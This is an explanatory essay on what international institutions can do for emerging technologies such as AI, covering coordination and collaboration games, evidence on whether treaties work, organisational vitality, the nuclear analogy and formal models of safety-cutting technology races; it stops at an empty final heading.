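# What international governance of emerging technologies can achieve beyond coordinating rules

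## What can international governance do besides making rules match?

International governance of emerging technologies is how states work together, through treaties, organisations and looser understandings, to manage technologies whose uses and dangers are still taking shape. Nuclear power was an emerging technology in 1945, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is one now. States do this work through international institutions, which are lasting sets of rules between them. Some institutions, such as diplomatic immunity, have no organisation to run them, while others do, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which governs almost all civil flights between countries.

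Several of the oldest intergovernmental organisations existed to make national practices match. Thompson and Snidal's *International organization* traces the rise of such bodies to the nineteenth century, when commerce began to connect distant economies. States founded the International Telegraphic Union in 1865, a postal union in 1874 and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures in 1875. By the early 1990s there were more than 300 intergovernmental organisations, although over a third of those that existed in 1981 were defunct by 1992.

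A familiar argument for governing a new technology internationally is that matching rules give companies one set of requirements and let products cross borders more easily. Defenders of international institutions often argue that they can also slow a dangerous race, get rivals to share safety knowledge, or manage a risk that starts in one country and affects another. These claims rely heavily on externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who had no part in a decision. For example, a factory that vents ozone-destroying gas raises the risk of skin cancer in countries whose governments never licensed it. Matching rules alone would not prevent this, because the rules could be equally lax everywhere.

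### Choosing alike and holding back

In *Coordination and collaboration*, Stein (1982) distinguished two situations in which states do better by deciding together than alone. Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the article with slight changes, gives the choice of which side of the road to drive on as an example of a coordination problem. Everyone gains from choosing the same side, and no one gains by switching once they have chosen. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

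| | B drives on the right | B drives on the left |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives on the right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A drives on the left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither driver cares which side of the road they use, as long as both use the same one. Once both drive on the right, a driver who switches to the left lowers his own payoff from 1 to 0, so a convention is enough. ICAO's language rule works similarly. Control centres keep enough English-speakers on duty to talk to any foreign pilot who does not speak the local language, and a pilot on an international route who refused to learn English would endanger his own aircraft first.

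In a collaboration problem, by contrast, everyone gains if all restrain themselves, but each gains more by not doing so while the others do. Stein's example is a shared pasture. Each herder's first choice is to graze freely while the others hold back. The second is for everyone to hold back, the third is for nobody to, and the last is to hold back alone. Scoring these outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) gives the payoff table of the prisoner's dilemma.

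| | B holds back | B breaks restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks restraint** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by breaking. If B breaks, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by breaking. A therefore does better by breaking whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both break and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help because it doesn't change these payoffs.

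Monitoring and penalties change the payoffs. The numbers are strictly only rankings, but we can treat them as quantities to see how. If other states notice a breach with probability *p* and then impose a penalty *c* on the offender, a breach while the other side holds back is worth 4 − *pc*, so holding back is the better choice when *pc* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, other states must catch more than half of all breaches. Because the two factors multiply, neither monitoring nor penalties can deter breaches without the other.

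If every breach brings a penalty of that size, each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does. But when both sides have broken restraint, nobody may be willing to punish either of them. If only a lone offender is punished, a state that expects the other to break restraint still does better by breaking it too (2 against 1), so both could still end up doing so. This weaker penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Inspection then also serves to reassure each side that the other is holding back. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting gases, changed the payoffs in a similar way by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, those that stayed out lost more trade.

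As this reasoning predicts, arms control agreements have to define cheating explicitly, make sure it is observable and lay down procedures for checking. Stein's example is SALT, the American-Soviet agreements on strategic arms. The International Coffee Agreement, which shared out a market, also had elaborate monitoring for the same reason.

The two problems are harder to separate in practice than in the tables. Parties to a coordination problem may all want to follow the same rule and yet disagree bitterly about which rule it should be. Stein imagines two cars at a crossroads. The drivers could let the car on the right go first, or agree that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens, which the Volkswagen owner has reason to resent. A party unhappy with such a deal openly threatens to leave in order to force a different rule, rather than cheating in secret.

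A coordination problem can also become a collaboration problem, as happened with radio frequencies for some newly independent countries. States had long shared out frequencies by registering whichever ones were free, which worked while the band had room. As newly independent countries found the band crowded, some came to prefer a jammed signal to no signal at all.

Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to the habit of treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of international cooperation. Coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas have different implications for how much organisation a regime (the literature's usual term for an international institution) needs, how stable it is and what part a dominant state plays. Snidal offered the coordination game as a supplement to the prisoner's dilemma, not a replacement. That seems right for emerging technologies,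 because a single treaty may combine a coordination problem, such as agreeing on a shared format for accident reports, with a prisoner's dilemma, such as limiting what anyone may build.

### What an institution supplies

If restraint needs monitoring and consequences, something has to provide them, and there is no world government to do it. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, explained why self-interested states would nevertheless want institutions. Institutions give states information about what others are doing and what counts as a breach. On Keohane's account, the harder such information is to get, the greater the demand for an institution that supplies it. Institutions also make bargaining easier. States with a standing forum and settled procedures do not have to negotiate the basics for each new question, and they can trade a concession on one issue for a gain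 on another. Stein objected that this account takes the wish for an agreement as given, when that wish is what needs explaining. The objection is fair, but the two accounts are broadly compatible. The payoff tables show when states want an agreement, and Keohane's argument shows why they would want a lasting institution rather than a string of separate deals.

Institutions also make reciprocity easier by helping states detect breaches sooner. Suppose two states face the payoffs in the second table every year, and each will permanently abandon restraint once it sees the other break it. Let a payoff next year be worth a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while breaking restraint is worth 4 now and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is better when *d* is greater than one half. If the breach goes unnoticed for a second year,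 the state that broke restraint gets 4 twice, and the threshold rises to about 0.71. Faster detection makes restraint rational for less patient governments, even if the only punishment is the other side's retaliation.

An agreement of this kind is self-enforcing in the broad sense that each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Stein used the word more narrowly, for cases like driving on the wrong side of the road, where the violator is worse off immediately, however others respond. He also doubted that reciprocity alone would sustain much restraint between states, because states can disappear and so cannot count on dealing with each other indefinitely, and because the stakes are often so high that fear of being exploited prevails. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) adds that states must agree on terms before they can enforce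 them. The prospect of a long future together makes enforcement easier but agreement harder, since states have more reason to hold out for better terms when a deal will last for decades.

In *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) argue that states set up organisations with offices and staff because these offer centralisation and independence. A central body can pool work that states would otherwise duplicate, and an independent one can do things that no interested party could do credibly. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, searched Iraq for a nuclear weapons programme. A purely American team might have found the same equipment, but other governments would have had more reason to doubt its report.

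Realists, who explain international relations mainly in terms of power, think most of this matters little. In Stein's statement of the problem, an institution is unnecessary if it fits what states already want and will fail if it does not, because states will keep pursuing their interests. History gives the sceptics some support. Thompson and Snidal conclude from it that international organisation has generally followed deeper changes in world politics rather than driven them. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War to keep the peace, never included the United States and did not prevent the Second World War.

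The dilemma does not hold in the second payoff table, however. There, both states want (3, 3) but get (2, 2) by acting separately, so an institution can change their conduct without changing their interests. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, attributes this position to a group of scholars who accept the realist picture of power-seeking states without a common ruler. They expect institutions to matter only under restrictive conditions, when separate action fails to reach an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, likewise held that states can realise common interests without a sovereign to enforce their agreements. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that such cooperation does not require one dominant power to run the system either.

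Two parts of the realist objection survive the reply. First, power still determines which common rule everyone adopts, as the Volkswagen example shows. Second, the reply assumes that each state cares about its own result. A state that cares only about its lead over a rival gains nothing from mutual restraint, because the gap is 0 whether both hold back or both break the agreement. Whether any agreement on restraint is possible depends heavily on how far governments think this way about a new technology.

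### Three ways of producing a public good

Some of the benefits at stake are global public goods, which benefit all countries regardless of who pays for them and are not depleted by use. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of disease as examples. Ocean fish stocks do not qualify because one fleet's catch leaves less for the others. Satellite networks do not qualify because their owners can exclude people, so economists call them club goods. Public goods tend to be undersupplied. A company that invests in AI safety bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, and governments are also tempted to wait for someone else to pay.

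How bad the shortage gets depends on how countries' contributions combine. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes goods that depend on the sum of all efforts, on the weakest link or on the single best effort. If three countries contribute 5, 3 and 1 units, the sum is 9, the weakest link is 1 and the best effort is 5. One more unit from the third country raises the sum to 10 and the weakest link to 2, but leaves the best effort at 5.

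Protecting the ozone layer depends on countries' combined efforts, because a tonne of gas does the same damage wherever it escapes. This is another collaboration problem, with many players and a strong temptation to free-ride. Slowing a technology race is similar when each participant's speed adds to the danger, though a race between two or three leaders has fewer players to monitor.

Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because any country that still had the virus could reinfect the rest. Many risks that cross borders work this way, including an escape from a badly run laboratory. Countries have a stronger incentive to contribute here than when the outcome depends on their total effort, because each country's effort makes a difference once the others have made theirs. A country that falls short may lack money or skill, in which case help does more good than punishment. Sharing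 a technology's benefits is one way to help.

Discoveries are the clearest example of a good that depends on the single best effort. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to test a dangerous system, or someone produces an authoritative assessment of a risk, nobody needs to repeat the work. A rich state may pay for such work by itself. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the term "privileged group" for states with enough resources and enough to gain to provide a good whatever others do. But a safety method can be kept secret. It is a club good until its owner publishes it, so an international institution's problem is then disclosure more than funding.

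### Harmonisation among the functions of an AI institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes in fairly detailed terms what international institutions might do about AI. It starts from externalities of the kind described above. AI systems could already help to reinvent dangerous chemicals and scan software for weaknesses, and malicious users could turn these abilities against people anywhere, so national regulation may fail to protect even the state that adopts it. The paper lists eight functions for international institutions and marks which of four objectives each would serve.

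| Function | Spreading beneficial technology | Harmonising regulation | Safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distribute and enable access | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Set safety norms and standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
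| Support implementation of standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Control inputs such as chips and data | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

Four model institutions would divide this work. A Commission on Frontier AI, comparable to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would build consensus. An AI Safety Project, modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN, would do research. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop AI systems and spread access to them. An Advanced AI Governance Organization, whose precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, would take the last four functions.

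Harmonising regulation is one of the four objectives, and it draws on only two functions, both of which also serve safe development. Monitoring is marked "No" under harmonisation and "Yes" under geopolitical risk. This fits Stein's distinction, since states that only want matching rules don't need inspectors, while rivals who have promised restraint do. Snidal is one of the paper's eleven authors, so the resemblance may be deliberate. The "No" is slightly overstated, because a country that can attract AI companies by undercutting a common standard has a reason to cheat on it, and harmonisation then needs monitoring too.

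The entries are specialists' judgements, not test results, and several of the specialists work for AI companies. Eight of the 32 entries are "Maybe", and five of those eight are in the column for safe development and use. Ho and colleagues are therefore least sure about this objective, which matters far more than harmonisation to the ambitious case for international governance. They also expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, and they leave open how to give states a reason to take part.

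## How can anyone tell whether an international agreement worked?

The natural way to check judgements like these is to look at earlier agreements. Their record is hard to interpret because nobody can observe what states would have done without them. Any claim that a treaty worked is partly a claim about this unseen alternative, which researchers call the counterfactual.

Suppose a government would build 100 missiles if left alone. Here is how it might behave under two imaginary treaties.

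| | Treaty limit | Built without the treaty | Built with the treaty | Does it comply? | Effect of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loose treaty** | 110 | 100 | 100 | Yes | None |
| **Strict treaty** | 60 | 100 | 70 | No | 30 fewer missiles |

A government might comply fully with a loose treaty and violate a strict one, even though only the strict treaty leads it to have fewer missiles than it otherwise would. An observer who looked only at compliance would wrongly rank the loose treaty higher. In real cases, the observer also has to guess how many missiles the government would have built without the treaty.

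Comparing a treaty's members with non-members does not show whether it worked, because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose each member would have built 20 missiles without the treaty but builds 15 because of it, while each non-member builds 50. Each member builds 35 fewer missiles than a non-member, but the treaty accounts for only 5 of that difference. Crediting it with the other 30, which would have existed without the treaty, is an error called a selection effect.

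### Does good compliance mean good cooperation?

By the early 1990s a group of political scientists and lawyers, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, had come to think that states generally keep their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. They attributed most breaches to unclear treaty language, weak administration or changes outside a government's control. They recommended better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state was doing.

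In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states usually comply with their agreements but disputed the lesson drawn from this. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that these orchestras switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. States also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating treaties that they expect to break.

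The board member needs a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In the missile example, the loose treaty has no depth and the strict one has a depth of 40. For real treaties, they suggest estimating what states would otherwise have done from conditions at the time of signing or from the trend before it, and they admit that both estimates are crude.

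Deeper treaties need more enforcement because they make cheating more tempting. Let *g* be what a state gains from one period of cheating, and *b* what it loses in each period for which its partner then suspends the treaty. With *d* again discounting later payoffs, a suspension of *n* periods deters cheating when

*g* < *b*(*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ).

With *d* at 0.95, the value that Downs and colleagues use, the sum in brackets is 0.95 for one period and about 1.85 for two, and it never exceeds 19, however long the suspension lasts. In their example, two countries start from tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a breach brings two periods of punishment, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper cuts should require longer punishment wherever the temptation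 to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

The American-Soviet arms agreements give this argument some support. The first SALT agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction. SALT II left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Complying with such terms is weak evidence of restraint. Downs and colleagues take a similar view of the Montreal Protocol, since most of the emissions cuts came before it was ratified.

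START, a later treaty that cut warheads by about 40 percent, fits the theory less well because it was deep but made no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts look deep in comparison with the past behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. They may be right, but the reply makes their theory harder to refute. Whenever a deep treaty holds without enforcement, the theory's defenders can revise their estimate of what would have happened without the treaty and call it shallow.

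Trade better supports the argument that tighter rules require stronger enforcement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), members used sanctions only once. When they accepted tighter rules and created the World Trade Organization (WTO), they also made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member rejects it. But a growing wish for open trade could have produced both changes, so the pattern does not prove that one required the other.

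Some violations also look deliberate. Under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, which is hard to explain by unclear wording. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who argues that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Countries may therefore appear to have complied with an agreement only because nobody looked closely.

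The theory covers only treaties that require states to give up something they would rather keep, and Downs and colleagues concede that it fails if prisoner's dilemmas are much rarer than game theorists suppose. They could not determine directly how common these dilemmas are, because outsiders cannot easily observe what governments really want.

### What 224 treaty evaluations found

Researchers have since tried to estimate treaty effects statistically across many cases. Some suspect that states join organisations whose rules match what they would do anyway. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, cites von Stein (2005), Mitchell and Hensel (2007), and Downs and colleagues for this view.

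The broadest test is a review of existing evaluations by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The team searched 11 databases, as Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders, and went through 24,096 records to find quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. They found 224, but only 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*. The combined analysis covered 53 treaties. The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed comparisons by policy field, enforcement and study design, which makes it less likely that the reviewers chose them because the results looked interesting.

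In their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. Studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, and GATT, a trade agreement, to a reduction. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

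These results show how clearly an effect stands out from zero rather than how large it is. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the reviewers converted each estimate to a Z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. An effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 and an effect of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 both give a Z of 2. More data will raise Z even if the effect stays the same. Trade economists have records for thousands of pairs of countries, so better measurement may explain part of trade's lead. An average that is indistinguishable from zero also does not show that every treaty in a field failed. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of these treaties may not have been studied rigorously.

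Even in trade, the evidence is mixed. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* combined 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and found a positive effect on average, but the individual estimates vary widely in size and some are negative.

Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with success was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to have larger effects, perhaps because including more countries means weakening the terms until all of them can accept.

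On balance, this evidence favours Downs and colleagues. Transparency was one of the remedies their opponents recommended, and it made no measurable difference by itself. This is to be expected, since a high chance of detection deters nobody if there is no penalty. Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, but trade may have a form of enforcement that a count of treaty clauses would miss. If a partner blocks a country's exports, that country can raise its own tariffs whatever the treaty provides.

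The link between enforcement and success also has a selection problem, because states may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The timing of the effects is ambiguous for a similar reason. Studies found larger effects around signing, much smaller ones at ratification and none when a treaty entered into force, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave. Alternatively, governments may sign after they have begun to change course, in which case a study that measures effects from the date of signing will attribute that change to the treaty.

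### Why dangerous technologies are harder to judge

Few of the 53 treaties concern dangerous technologies, so they don't establish that technology treaties need enforcement to be worthwhile. Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without it. A shared format for accident reports, for example, solves a coordination problem and may need no sanctions. "Transparency" also covers very different arrangements. A government that reports on its own human rights record reveals much less than one that lets foreign inspectors into a reactor.

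A bigger difficulty is that the disasters these treaties are meant to prevent are rare, so there may be none to study statistically. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of fifty years without one is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, compared with 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, without the treaty. Someone who initially thought the treaty was equally likely to have this effect or none should be only about 62 percent confident that it worked after fifty years without a catastrophe.

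Because disasters are rare, researchers have to measure something more frequent, such as weapons built, dangerous tests carried out or accidents reported. They also need a separate argument that these numbers affect the chance of disaster. A treaty could halve the number of warheads and still leave the risk of an accidental launch unchanged.

Still, given the review's findings, anyone who proposes a technology treaty with no consequences for breaking it should explain why it would do better than the average environmental or security treaty.

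### Active, dormant and dead organisations

An organisation that has stopped working cannot inspect anyone or spread safety knowledge, so counting existing institutions overstates how much governance there is. Gray examined whether 70 economic organisations, all aiming for free trade among their members, were actually working between 1948 and 2013. She judged them by whether they met and whether their members traded as much as would be expected.

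Gray estimated expected trade with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language or border. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as the model predicted. If it stayed active but its members traded less than predicted, she called it a zombie. She classed it as dead if a standard yearbook of international organisations marked it as inactive or no longer listed it, however much its members traded.

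Across all years combined, Gray classed about 52 percent of organisations as alive, 38 percent as zombies and 10 percent as dead. Zombie organisations can also revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, became a zombie in 1994 after conflict among its members, but she classed it as alive again in 2013.

A gravity model's errors average out at about zero across the countries used to fit it, so some pairs of countries will fall short of its predictions however well their organisations perform. The 38 percent is therefore not a failure rate. A living organisation also does not necessarily cause its members' trade. Gray points out that states belong to several overlapping agreements, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused it.

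The 10 percent figure also seems to conflict with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations*, which found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. Much of the gap may arise because the 10 percent is a share of yearly records, while the other figure is a share of organisations. An organisation that worked for 18 years and was then listed as dead for two would be dead in only 10 percent of its yearly records, but would still count as one dead organisation. The two studies also cover different periods and kinds of organisation.

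Gray found that organisations were more likely to be active if their staff had real authority and their offices were in attractive cities. She measured a city's attractiveness by the hardship pay the US State Department gives its employees there. Governments that care about an organisation might both give it these advantages and keep it active, though Gray tried to account for this by controlling for how similarly its members voted at the United Nations.

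*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), a later policy brief, replaced the three categories with four states: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. Gray also warned that an active organisation does not necessarily perform well. Dormancy can be useful because it preserves legal authority and experience at low cost. The body that coordinated the Marshall Plan, American aid to rebuild Europe after the Second World War, lost its purpose when the money ran out in the 1950s. Its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A dormant technology agency might likewise be worth keeping if states could revive it faster than they could negotiate a new one.

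### What the nuclear analogy can show

Because there are so few comparable treaties, writers on AI often reason from nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She found them through keyword searches of academic databases, preprints and the web, and by following their references. She excluded works that made no recommendation for AI, so the review would tend to miss writers who examined nuclear history and concluded that it offers no guidance.

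Critics often say that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly. Hatz replies that much of the literature comparing them does not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, and its failures can serve as warnings. Early proposals for international control of nuclear technology were also bold, which makes similar ideas about AI easier to discuss.

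That is a fair defence of using the analogy as a source of ideas, but not as evidence that a policy will work. Even to use it as a warning, we need to know why the earlier effort failed. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) attribute its failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) stress Soviet suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent. All of these may have contributed, and we cannot tell from a single failure which was decisive. An AI agreement that treated rivals more fairly might still fail for one of the other reasons.

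Hatz also reports limits that the works themselves acknowledge. Ord (2022) notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that they have only one case and a possibly biased record.

A historical comparison is most persuasive when the feature that explains the outcome of the old case is also present in the new one. Uranium and advanced computer chips, for example, are both physical goods that governments can try to control at the point of supply. The comparison weakens once someone has trained an AI model, because others can copy the model without the chips used to train it. Saying that AI is like or unlike nuclear weapons therefore explains very little unless one specifies which feature is being compared.

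### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about international agreements comes in roughly four grades, each supporting different kinds of claim. A formal model, such as the tariff example, can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. It can also show that a proposed mechanism is coherent, or reveal an unstated condition, such as the need for penalties as well as monitoring. It cannot show that real governments have the preferences it assumes.

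A single case can show that something is possible, such as rivals letting inspectors into their missile bases. Documents and testimony may also show how a decision came about, which national statistics cannot. But one case is weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen elsewhere, especially if researchers chose it because it was a success.

Statistical comparison can estimate an agreement's average effect and test whether a pattern extends beyond famous examples, but its value depends heavily on how well it handles selection. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* used trends and forecasts to estimate what global cigarette consumption would have been without the treaty. It also separated the effect of adopting the treaty from the effect of the policies the treaty recommends. The same distinction matters for technology, because a safety test can work well even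 if the treaty promoting it led nobody to use it.

Experiments deal with selection most directly because researchers assign participants to groups at random, so the groups differ only by chance apart from the treatment. Researchers can't randomly assign treaties to states, but they can randomise what survey respondents read or what players in a bargaining game know about each other. Gray cites one experiment on American public support for leaving international organisations. Such experiments can establish what caused the participants' choices, but other evidence is needed to show that governments would choose in the same way.

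## Why do states race when all would be safer going slower?

In a technology race, states or firms gain from being first, which gives them a reason to spend less on safety. There have been too few such races to study statistically, so most reasoning about them relies on formal models. People disagree about whether AI development fits the models' assumptions.

In a simple model, two states are developing the same dangerous technology, and each can be careful or hasty. Each values winning at 1, a win by its rival at 0.2, and a disaster, which would hit both, at 0. If both are careful, the chance of disaster is 5 percent, and each is equally likely to win if they avoid disaster. If only one is hasty, the chance of disaster is 20 percent, and the hasty state wins 80 percent of the time when there is no disaster. If both are hasty, the chance of disaster is 35 percent, and each is again equally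 likely to win if they avoid it.

When both are careful, each has an expected payoff of 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.57. The same calculation gives the other payoffs, and A's is listed first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.288, 0.672 |
| **A is hasty** | 0.672, 0.288 | 0.39, 0.39 |

If B is careful, A gets 0.672 from haste and 0.57 from care. If B is hasty, A gets 0.39 from haste and 0.288 from care. A does better by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both states therefore rush and get 0.39 each, with seven times the risk of disaster, when they could have had 0.57 each by both being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the shared pasture, except that the state that breaks restraint also endangers itself. Haste adds 15 percentage points to a state's own risk of disaster, but the state still gains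 because its chance of winning rises by more.

### Two ways to make care pay

An institution could help by making haste easier to detect. Suppose a state's rival notices its haste with probability *q* and immediately becomes hasty too. Against a careful rival, haste is then worth 0.39*q* + 0.672(1 − *q*), which is less than the 0.57 from care once *q* exceeds about 0.36. Above that level, the rival's response is enough of a penalty to make care self-enforcing. But as in any assurance game, the two states could still end up racing if neither trusts the other.

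The other way to end the race is to make losing less bad. If a rival's win is worth 0.8 to a state instead of 0.2, two careful states get 0.855 each, while a state that turns hasty against a careful rival gets only 0.768. Against a hasty rival, a state gets 0.672 by staying careful and 0.585 by being hasty too. Care is now best whatever the rival does, so the two states need neither inspection nor trust. This holds once a rival's win is worth more than about 0.52. Governments might reach that point if they feared each other less or believed the winner would share the technology.

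### How much safety a race leaves

Real developers choose how careful to be, not just whether to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and many later papers on AI races extend or criticise its model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

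A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The two states in the example above have an enmity of 0.8. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is large, a less skilled team usually cannot catch up by skimping.

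Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But in the one case out of *n* where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

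A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. Weaker teams therefore take fewer precautions, because they are less likely to win without taking risks.

If everyone's capabilities are public, the best team's choice of safety level depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, which rises with its lead.

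Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of these cases, so the chance of disaster has one formula when μ is low and another when it is high. Here *k* = *en* − *e* + 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster, low μ | Chance of disaster, high μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), for μ < *en* | 0 |
| **Only their own** | *x*/*k* | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)*k*], for μ < *k* | *k*ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |
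| **Everyone's** | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)], for μ < *e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |

A few values show how the pieces interact.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody's known | Own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving enmity cuts the danger almost in half (second row), and adding three teams raises it sharply (third row). The one exception to the effect of numbers is that extra teams can make the race slightly safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

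Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of how states deploy risky technologies, gives similar weight to enmity. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the trailing state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

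The percentages mean little, because nobody knows what μ or *e* would be for a real technology. The directions are more useful. Most are what one would expect, but surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, not even their own, and in three of the four rows publishing everyone's capabilities is at least as dangerous as leaving each team to know only its own. This complicates the case for having an international institution make a race more transparent.

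### Should rivals know who is ahead?

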